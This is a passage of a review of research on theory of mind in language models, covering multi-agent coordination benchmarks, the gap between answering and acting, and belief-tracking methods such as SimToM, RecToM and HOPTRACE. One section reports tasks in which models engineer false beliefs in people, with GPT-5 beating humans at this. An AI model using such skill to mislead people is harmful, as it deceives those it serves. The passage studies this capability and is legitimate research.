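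Both checks assume that somebody knows everything, so they show that a solution exists, but not that agents who each know only their own part could reliably find it with a few messages. The models got twice as many turns and messages as the trial run allowed, but there are no human scores to show how hard the tasks are for people.

A team succeeds if all the physical conditions hold at the end. The knowledge conditions don't count towards success but become questions that the agents answer afterwards, such as what another agent would say about whether the fridge is open. Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times with seven models, on a standard set and a hard set that drew more heavily on tasks earlier models had failed. The table gives average percentages for single runs, except in the last column.

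| Model | Standard, acting | Standard, answering | Hard, acting | Hard, answering | Hard, answering right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 | 15.0 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 | 25.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 | 2.5 |
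| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 | 5.0 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 | 16.4 |

No model completed any hard task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues compare this zero with the 45.0% average for answering questions, but that average is for single runs. A fair comparison is 5.2% on hard tasks with 45.0% on questions for single runs, or zero with 16.4% for success in all three runs. The zero isn't very informative, because a model with a 5% chance of success on every run would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000, and the published error margins imply that each model attempted only 40 tasks per set.

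On the hard tasks, the gap between answering and acting is large by either measure. On the standard tasks it disappears on average, and both Gemini models acted better than they answered. How Juneja and colleagues selected tasks could explain some of this difference. They normally accepted a task only if a model failed it with private information and passed once everything was shared, and the hard set favored tasks that models had failed even more. Selecting for failed actions but not for failed answers would widen the gap by itself. This selection doesn't explain why the models answered so many more questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard one, which remains puzzling.

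The failures are easier to understand from the logs than from the scores. In one task, a team had to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet. Only agent 0 knew which cabinet, and it couldn't enter the kitchen. It spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone where the frame went. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed the wrong cabinet and told agent 2 to put the frame there. By the time agent 0 sent the right cabinet number, the task was almost over. In another task, an agent knew which table a glass belonged on but could write to only one partner. It twice tried to write to someone else, and its one successful message mentioned a chest of drawers.

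Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to breakdowns in sharing or using knowledge. That figure is probably too high. In one example, an agent opened a fridge and never told its partners. This broke a knowledge condition, but the task only needed the fridge to be open, and it was. The team was also still looking for a bottle near the end, which more likely explains the failure. *ToMAS* (2026), a test built from the failures of working multi-agent systems, warns against counting every coordination failure as a failure to understand a partner, since some come from the communication protocol, the tools or the design of the system.

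### How many of the tasks need second-order reasoning

Juneja and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen tasks by hand and found that 49 had the nesting depth they had assigned. But 20 of the 50 only required an agent to know a fact, so the check confirmed that 29 tasks involve knowledge of another agent's knowledge. In the full set, 188 of the 300 tasks have such a goal.

A task passed the check if the agent at the outer end of the chain couldn't see the fact and had to rely on communication. Of the 49 valid tasks, 33 required a relay through a third agent and 16 needed only one direct message. Passing the check doesn't establish that any agent has to reason about nested knowledge. If agent 1 writes "I've put the bowl on the table", agent 0 learns where the bowl is and also that agent 1 knows it. Because the knowledge conditions don't affect success, a team can complete a task without any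 agent considering who knows what anyone else knows. *EnactToM* is a good test of whether agents pass on what their partners need, but its results provide little evidence of how many levels of nested knowledge agents can track.

### Arranging what others will believe

Slater and colleagues built tasks that test a more controlled form of acting on beliefs. The model must move objects and people around until the people hold specified beliefs. In one task, Olivia must believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model can put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

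Of the 600 tasks, 160 involve only true beliefs and 440 include at least one false belief. The table gives pass rates as percentages. The last column covers the question-answering version of the false-belief tasks. The rates for true beliefs are calculated from the published variances.

| | True beliefs, acting | False beliefs, acting | False beliefs, answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
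| Humans | 89.4 | 54.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

GPT-5 did far better than people on false beliefs and about as well on true ones. The 40 paid online participants had all passed two practice tasks, and they used a click-and-drag display because people had done unexpectedly badly on a text version in a pilot. These conditions made the comparison fairly favorable to people, although someone who arranges meetings for a living might do better than these participants. The models' scores varied more than people's between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception.

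Claude 3 Haiku matched people at creating true beliefs but failed all but one of the tasks that required creating a false belief. A model can create a true belief by letting everybody watch, which takes little understanding of who knows what. To create a false belief, it has to keep someone away at the right moment. Slater and colleagues find the difference modestly reassuring because it suggests that models are better at informing people than at misleading them. For GPT-5, however, the difference was only 8 points, compared with 35 for the human participants. The results also don't measure whether the models would choose to mislead anyone, only what they could do when told to.

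As expected, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions correctly on more than 80% of the false-belief tasks but could bring about the beliefs in fewer than half. GPT-5 showed no such gap. It succeeded at acting but failed the questions on 74 tasks, and did the reverse on 62, so for GPT-5, answering questions about beliefs wasn't simply an easier first step towards acting on them. Slater and colleagues can't explain why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models to work as agents may make tasks in that format easier.

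### Why GPT-5 did so much better than the household teams

*EnactToM* tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 but not the older GPT-5. GPT-5.4 completed only 17.5% of the standard tasks and 3.3% of the hard ones. The two results are compatible, because Slater and colleagues left out most of the steps that Ana had to take. In their tasks, the goal specifies who must believe what, so the model doesn't have to notice that anyone's knowledge matters. The model can see the whole world and doesn't have to ask or tell anyone anything. The other characters go where it sends them and do nothing on their own, whereas agent 1 in the household acted on a wrong guess while agent 0 was busy elsewhere.

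Evidence from *EnactToM* supports this explanation. When Juneja and colleagues included instructions on how to coordinate in the private information, such as whom to ask and what to pass on, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. This suggests that part of the difficulty is working out what to say and to whom. The agents still failed more than half the tasks with this help, so the remaining difficulty must come from carrying out the plan or from something the instructions didn't cover.

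VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tried to separate how much hidden information lowers performance from how much communicating does. In their task, which builds on *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, three directors each see one side of a block structure and tell a builder what to do. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's progress after 20 turns when it played every role, as a share of the whole structure.

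| Arrangement | Progress in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One builder who sees all three sides | 62.4 |
| Directors and a builder, all of whom see all three sides | 10.1 |
| Directors who each see one side | 5.8 |

Most of the loss came when directors were introduced, before anyone had anything to hide. That drop overstates how much communicating hurt performance, because the lone builder also had a helper program that offered three suitable moves every turn. Even so, 10.1 points is very little for a team whose members could all see the answer.

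Directors also often gave instructions about their own side after it was complete, when nothing they said about it could be useful. Builders who followed these instructions made more failed moves. By Ana's formula, speaking in this situation has a value of zero or less, so it is a mistake even when sending a message carries no penalty.

### Choosing the same word without talking

When agents exchange messages, they may clear up a misunderstanding as they talk, which can hide it from researchers. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) allowed no messages in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. They are looking for a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

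In one scenario the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

| Who knows the other's profession | Intended word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for the tailor's word, so the tailor should aim for the surgeon's |
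| Neither player | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

The prompt states who knows whose profession, so the models don't have to track any events. They only have to use what it says.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such scenarios with three different prompts, for 1,260 games in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the intended word almost every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither did, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models, which were smaller, succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew the other's profession, though this was better than the one in sixteen expected if both players chose at random. When neither player knew, these models almost always failed without the instruction to think about the other player's knowledge.

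In the one-sided games, the informed player usually made the mistake. The tailor picked "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon also knew who was playing. The models' written reasoning often confused what one player knew with what both knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, at least one of them usually picked the word for its own profession. In a fair number of failed games, the reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the model still chose a word that didn't match. This fits the explanation that beliefs and actions aren't properly connected.

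Some of the intended answers are debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon, which would make "stitches" a sensible choice even when neither player has information about the other. In the one-sided games, the surgeon's prompt says that the other player knows the surgeon's profession, but not that the other player knows the surgeon lacks the same information. The tailor's prompt does include that point, and the tailor made most of the mistakes, so the omission can't explain the main result. A bigger concern is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, also generated the scenarios and classified the errors, so its associations between words and professions were the standard for the other models. Rocca and colleagues don't yet have scores for people.

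*Mind or Message?* (2026) tested agents with private priorities in simulated conversations. When an agent had to say what its partner believed the agent's top priority was, its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper concludes that agents track the conversation, not the private facts behind it. But the agents' answers also matched their own true top priority 68.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error, so they may often have assumed that the partner had understood them correctly.

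### What narrows the gap

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examines the gap in three open-weight models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories in which a character lacks important information. For example, a shopper picks up an item with a hidden defect. The model has to say whether she knows about the defect, what she will do next, and whether her behaviour is reasonable.

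Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about reasonableness. Each question had two options, so random guessing would get about half right. Llama must usually have predicted what the shopper would do if she knew about the defect, even though it could correctly answer that she didn't.

Saxena and colleagues tried several remedies, including a reminder about the character's mental state and putting answered questions from the same family of stories in the prompt. They also tried test-time training, which used those answered questions to make a few small adjustments to the model, then undid the adjustments before the next item.

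| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No help | 28.9% |
| Test-time training | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Answered questions in the prompt | 66.0% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7% |

The reminder produced most of the improvement, which suggests that Llama had some ability it wasn't using. But 63.2% is not very far above guessing, so the model was still well short of dependable. The reminder mainly stopped it from systematically choosing the wrong answer. The answered questions raised its score on behaviour but lowered its score on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%, so they can't simply have taught it to account for what the shopper didn't know.

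In a harder test of how beliefs, emotions and intentions change over time, Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a table of the characters' correct mental states. With seven or eight options per question, Qwen 2.5 7B still scored only 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and gpt-oss 20B 14.5%, so not knowing the mental states can't have been the main problem for these models. Ackerman's weakest models also gained little from a correct list of who knew what, while the stronger ones improved a great deal.

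Prompting can also fail to change behaviour. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text on a task where agents coordinate through nonverbal signals. Telling the models to reason at a particular order of theory of mind had no reliable effect on what they did. Most models didn't produce clear signals, and when signals were clear, partners failed to act on them.

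These comparisons score a model's answers against the truth, so a model that acts on its own wrong belief can look as if it has failed to act on what it knows. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) avoided this by checking whether a model's action made sense given the belief it had just stated. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five games with hidden information, such as poker with a very small deck. At each decision, the model chose an action and, in a separate request, gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding. The researchers calculated which actions would be best if those probabilities were right.

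A random action would have been among the best 36% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. In games where a model's play responded to the situation at all, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points below it. These links between belief and action are weak, but the request for a belief described an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, while the request for an action didn't describe the opponent. A model might therefore have acted sensibly on a belief other than the one it stated.

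No results on these tests seem to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each did much better than the other models in their studies, and both are well behind the current best, so a gap measured in an 8-billion-parameter Llama may be weak evidence about a new frontier model. The household task results are more worrying because GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro also did badly on those tasks.

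Higher scores would not show how a model achieved them. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes testing this more directly by changing a model's internal representation of its partner's belief in the middle of a game such as Hanabi, without asking the model about beliefs, and checking whether its next move changes. If the move stayed the same, the model would have been representing the belief without using it.

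## Prompts, training and external records that improve tracking

To answer a question about the coin story, a model has to work out who had access to each event, keep track of what everyone believes as a result, and find the belief the question is about. Methods for improving models differ in how much of this work they take over. A prompt leaves all the work to the model but can make the model do one part before another. Training changes how the model does the work. With an external record, the model only has to turn the story into entries, and an ordinary program looks up the answer.

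### Hiding what a character missed

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, a method that splits each question into two requests. In the first, the model reads the story and lists the events that a character knows about. In the second, it sees only that list and answers the question. In one of the paper's examples, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man replaces it with oat milk without her seeing. The list of events she knows about doesn't mention oat milk, so the model is unlikely to say that she thinks she served it.

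Models from 2023 did better when one request had them filter the story down to what a character knows and a separate request asked the question. On two-option false-belief questions from ToMi, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 25.5% to 87.8% and GPT-3.5's from 67.3% to 81.0%. Telling GPT-3.5 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 34.0%. Separating the requests was important, because GPT-3.5 scored only 58.8% when it had to filter the story and answer in a single request.

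Most of the remaining errors came from the filtering. When paid annotators wrote the filtered stories, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly, both on ToMi and on BigToM, which has more natural stories. The model could usually infer what a character believed once the annotators had identified what the character knew.

Filtering helps current models less. On HOPTOM, You et al. found that GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well with SimToM as with step-by-step reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.8% with SimToM and 57.7% without it. HOPTOM is a hard test for this method because most of its questions nest several characters' beliefs. On the FANToM conversations, Lei et al. found that SimToM still raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88.0% to 93.2%.

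### Writing down what a character doesn't know

A model that filters a story can delete something the character does know, and it can't recover that information when it answers. The method in *PICTURE* leaves the story unfiltered. The prompt asks which events a character does and does not know about, then tells the model to think step by step. In a second request, the model extracts the answer from this reasoning.

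In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves, and Owen then moves the radish to a bottle. With SimToM, GPT-3.5 deleted both the sentence about the crate and the move, and wrongly answered that Liam would look in the bottle. With the new prompt, it wrote that Liam knew about the crate but not about the move, and answered correctly. In a check of 50 false-belief questions, the model with SimToM treated known events as unknown in 30% of cases and unknown events as known in 18%. With the new prompt, these figures fell to 6% and 2%.

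Across four models and three benchmarks, the method beat the best competing prompt on false-belief questions by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Some of its advantage over SimToM comes from the instruction to think step by step. On FANToM's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 27.0% with SimToM, 52.8% with SimToM plus step-by-step reasoning, and 58.1% with the new method. On BigToM, the scores were 70.4%, 74.2% and 86.0%, so most of the improvement there came from the change of method.

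Six ways of asking what a character knew gave GPT-3.5 similar scores on ToMi's false-belief questions, between 82.3% and 83.5%. Telling the model to completely ignore what the character thought still gave 76.7%, while an irrelevant remark about the weather gave 57.8%. Even a dismissive mention of the character's thoughts may have led the model to take them into account. Yang and colleagues' reminders to focus on what characters knew had a similar effect.

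GPT-3.5 still made mistakes about the order of events. In one story, Emma is in the lounge when Alexander moves some peas to a bathtub, and she leaves two lines later. The model wrote that she didn't know about the move "because she exited the lounge before it happened". In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 80% misjudged what a character knew, sometimes because of mistakes about order.

The other 20% skipped a necessary step, often in second-order questions. When asked where Logan thinks Lucas will look for some broccoli, the model worked through what Logan knew and gave Logan's own belief about where the broccoli was, without accounting for Lucas having missed the move. This weakness isn't surprising, since the prompt covers only one character's knowledge.

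### Showing the model worked examples

A prompt can also include worked examples. In Wilf and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's accuracy on BigToM's false-belief questions rose from 70.5% to 90.5% when the prompt included three examples of correct filtering, the step the model had been getting wrong.

In *Who Sees What?*, Annese, Patania and colleagues (2025) had less success with examples of good decisions. In their simulated household, a director asks a matcher to fetch an object, and each can see only nearby places. o3-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, played both roles. If the director asks for a tie and the matcher sees a red one, the director may mean another tie that the matcher can't see, so the matcher should look around or ask before taking anything.

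A planning program worked out efficient solutions, and o3-mini wrote a reason for each step. The matcher received examples from six kinds of situation and was tested on a seventh. Without examples, it chose the right object first in 66% of 35 trials. With each of the six sets of examples, it did so in 60% to 63%, only one or two fewer trials. One set, which compared the best action with the alternatives, slightly reduced the average number of steps, from 3.11 to 2.97, and questions, from 0.91 to 0.83. In two of the seven situations, the matcher almost always took the wrong object first, with or without examples.

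The planning program didn't explicitly model the director, which may explain why its solutions helped so little. They showed the matcher what to do, but not how to work out what the director could see. Annese and colleagues recommend adding explicit belief tracking, and their negative result is not evidence against methods that include it.

### Training models to write rules

Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained small models to write a rule before each answer. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. The rule is meant to connect what a character believes with what she does, which Llama 3.1 8B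 often failed to do in Saxena and colleagues' tests.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here the model wrote eight responses to each question. A response gained two points if its answer was right and lost two if it was wrong. It also gained or lost half a point depending on whether it followed the required format, including an "if" rule. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce reference responses. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks for five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

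| Training | What the model writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 45.5% |
| None | Rule and answer | 52.4% |
| Supervised | Rule and answer | 61.4% |
| Supervised | Answer | 66.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Free reasoning and answer | 67.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Rule and answer | 74.2% |

The lead of about 7 points over free reasoning overstates what the rules contribute. Before reinforcement learning, the rule-writing models had a short round of supervised training on reference rules and answers, which the free-reasoning models didn't have. Without the supervised training, the lead was only 0.8 points. To find out how much the rules add, the researchers would have to give both groups comparable supervised training.

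The scoring also never checks whether a rule makes sense. After training, the smallest model correctly answered that Noah would look for a sweater in the bucket, but that answer can't have followed from the rule it wrote, "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket."

It is also unclear whether the gain would carry over to other tests, because the training and test questions came from the same four benchmarks. The rules' lead over free reasoning averaged 11 to 12 points on ToMi and Hi-ToM, which build their stories from templates, but 4 points on BigToM and 2 on OpenToM, which have more natural stories. The larger models had little room to improve on BigToM and OpenToM, so this difference doesn't clearly show that training fitted the models to the templates. But many nested questions in ToMi and Hi-ToM can be answered with a shortcut, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether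 the model reasoned well or used the shortcut.

Oh and colleagues do report a kind of transfer, but to another model rather than another benchmark. They gave GPT-4o mini the rules that the trained models had written for the test questions. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters improved its accuracy in almost every case, while rules from smaller models lowered it.

However, some of these rules give away the answer. For one Hi-ToM story, the largest model's rule ends with where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is, so GPT-4o mini could have copied the answer. The same rule also contains the false claim that Benjamin never entered the cellar. It would be unwise to assume that the trained models have become better at tracking beliefs in general until somebody tests them on a benchmark they didn't train on, such as FANToM or HOPTOM.

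### From timelines to nested perspectives

*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the model build a more structured record by numbering the events in a story and listing what each character was aware of and when. A separate tool then finds the times when all the characters named in a question were aware of what was happening. "Where does John think Bob will look for the celery?" becomes a question about where Bob would look, based only on those shared times. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's second-order questions from 65.5% to 94.5%.

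The method assumes that if two people saw the same event, each knows that the other saw it. In the window story, Amy and Ben both see the cake go into the cupboard, but Amy doesn't notice Ben at the window, so she thinks he believes it is in the fridge. The method counts the event as shared and wrongly concludes that Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is in the cupboard. Two people's shared times are also the same regardless of who is named first in the question, so they can't capture a difference between what Amy thinks about Ben and what Ben thinks about Amy.

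Lei and colleagues' method, RecToM, avoids this by building one perspective inside another. The model writes down the state of the world after each event. It then builds Amy's version of the story, leaving out the events she couldn't observe and assuming her beliefs stay the same during them. Next it builds Ben's version from Amy's, which omits his secret look through the window. The cake's final location in that version is the answer.

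Writing down the states helped even a strong model. When GPT-5.4 kept only a list of observed events, its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 100% to 93.0%. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points when the models, instead of a program, applied routine updates to the states. However, GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens per question on Hi-ToM with RecToM, compared with 600 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On FANToM, models using RecToM also sometimes assumed that a latecomer who caught only the end of a conversation had heard all of it.

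### How HOPTRACE answers a question

TimeToM and RecToM take the model through many separate requests. With HOPTRACE, You and colleagues have the model read the story once and write a record of each event. A record states where the object is, whose own belief about it changes, and who had access to the event. It also shows who knew about that access. The window story needs three records:

```
Record  Cake is in  Own belief changes  Access
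1       fridge      Amy, Ben            {Amy, Ben}
2       cupboard    Amy, Ben            {Ben} -> {Amy}
3       oven        Amy                 {Amy}
```

People inside the same braces all had access and knew that the others did. The arrow in record 2 means that Ben saw that Amy had access, but Amy didn't see that Ben had it. A record can also mark someone who others wrongly believe saw the event.

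A fixed program then works through the question one layer at a time. For the outermost person, it finds the latest record that changed that person's own belief. For each further layer, it starts again from the latest record and looks for one whose access entry covers all the names so far. An entry covers them if the first person is in the first group and each later person is in the same group as the previous one or in the next group along an arrow. The answer is the location in the record found for the last layer.

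```
Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?
  Amy:            record 3
  Amy, Ben:       not 3, because Ben had no access
                  not 2, because Amy isn't in the first group
                  record 1  ->  fridge

Where does Ben think Amy thinks the cake is?
  Ben:            record 2
  Ben, Amy:       not 3, because Ben had no access
                  record 2  ->  cupboard

Where does Ben think Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is?
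  Ben:            record 2
  Ben, Amy:       record 2
  Ben, Amy, Ben:  not 3, because Ben had no access
                  not 2, because no arrow leads from Amy to Ben
                  record 1  ->  fridge
```

All three answers are right. In the last case, Ben realises that Amy didn't notice him, so he expects her to think that he still believes the cake is in the fridge. Only the search for the last layer determines the answer, but the earlier searches show which event settled each layer, so a person can check them against the story.

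### Accuracy and cost

You et al. compared the methods on the 500 certified questions about HOPTOM's narratives, in which every layer depends on a different event. The accuracy figures are average percentages for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all run without extended thinking.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All | Tokens per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
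| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 | – |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 55.3 | 86,259 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 | 164,641 |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 | 4,235 |

HOPTRACE was much more accurate than TimeToM from third order upwards, but no better at second order. GPT-6 Sol answered 83% of the second-order questions correctly with TimeToM and 70% with HOPTRACE. This is a significant weakness, because people probably need to know what one person thinks another believes far more often than they need to answer a fourth-order question.

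HOPTRACE used one request per story to answer nine questions, while TimeToM and RecToM each used more than 30 to answer five. HOPTRACE uses fewer tokens partly because it reuses the same records across questions. For a single question about a story, it would still use about a quarter as many tokens as TimeToM and an eighth as many as RecToM, if the tokens those two methods use are divided evenly between questions.

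RecToM did much worse in this comparison than in its developers' own tests. On Hi-ToM, it scored 79.2% with GPT-6 Sol, whereas Lei et al. had reached 100% with GPT-5.4. Hi-ToM's contradictory official answers, which can limit a consistent model to 88.5%, could explain some of the gap. You et al. also adapted the prompts, which may have made RecToM less effective. HOPTRACE's best score on Hi-ToM was 87.6%, close to the 88.5% limit, so it may have had almost no room to improve.

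Thinking helps, as it did in Ackerman's game, but the records still improve results when models think. With thinking enabled for both direct answers and record writing, the models averaged 83.2% on fourth-order questions with HOPTRACE and 60.5% when they answered directly. At fifth order, the averages were 85.8% and 57.9%. All four models did better with HOPTRACE at both orders.

Claude Opus 5.5's gain from HOPTRACE is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the model no longer having to answer in its own words. On the certified narrative questions, the model scored 59.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 76.8% with HOPTRACE, whose program takes its answer directly from the records. When it could choose from seven options, it answered 89.2% correctly without any special method.

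### Where the remaining errors come from

You et al. removed one part of HOPTRACE at a time and measured how much accuracy fell across all 900 narrative questions, including the easier controls. Replacing the groups and arrows with a plain list of who had access lowered average accuracy by 23.5 points. If record 2 used a plain list, the program would wrongly answer that Amy thinks Ben believes the cake is in the cupboard.

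The largest loss, 39.9 points, came from making the program step back through the individual characters' own beliefs instead of starting its search again for each layer. In the window story, this again gives the cupboard as the answer.

When the model did the lookup instead of the program, average accuracy fell by 20.4 points. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as with the program, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 29.2%. The two strongest models could therefore follow the lookup rules when given the records.

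The main difficulty is writing correct records. The program answered all 90 questions about HOPTOM's ten basic plots correctly when it had correct records, but only 73.1% when it had records the models wrote, so every error on these questions came from the records. The perfect score is weaker evidence that the program could handle other stories, because You and colleagues planned the plots and questions around the same kind of record before writing the stories.

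Earlier results also suggest that models struggle mainly with working out who knows what. GPT-3.5 reached 96% on false-belief questions when people filtered the stories, and Ackerman's more capable models usually chose the right action when they received a list of what each player knew. HOPTRACE's results narrow down the difficulty, because a record has to include who knew about someone else's access as well as who had access. Qwen3-32B often left out one-sided observations and mistaken assumptions about who was watching. HOPTRACE raised its accuracy across all 1,800 HOPTOM questions from 25.3% to only 38.7%, while the same program raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 33.2% to 67.7%.

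### Beliefs that the records can't represent

HOPTRACE records only definite beliefs. Each belief has one value, which stays until a later record replaces it. A record can show that Ben believes the coin is in the red box, but not that he is 70% sure. If a listener rejects what somebody tells her, the record can leave her belief unchanged, but it can't show that she half trusts the speaker. You et al. leave uncertainty and graded trust to future work.

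The records also don't cover beliefs that an observer infers from indirect cues. If Dana walks straight to the room with the key, that is some reason to think she knew where it was. But if the story never mentions her seeing the key or hearing about it, there is no event to record. Handling her case would require both a record of who had access to what and probabilities like those in LaBToM, Ying and colleagues' model of the maze player.
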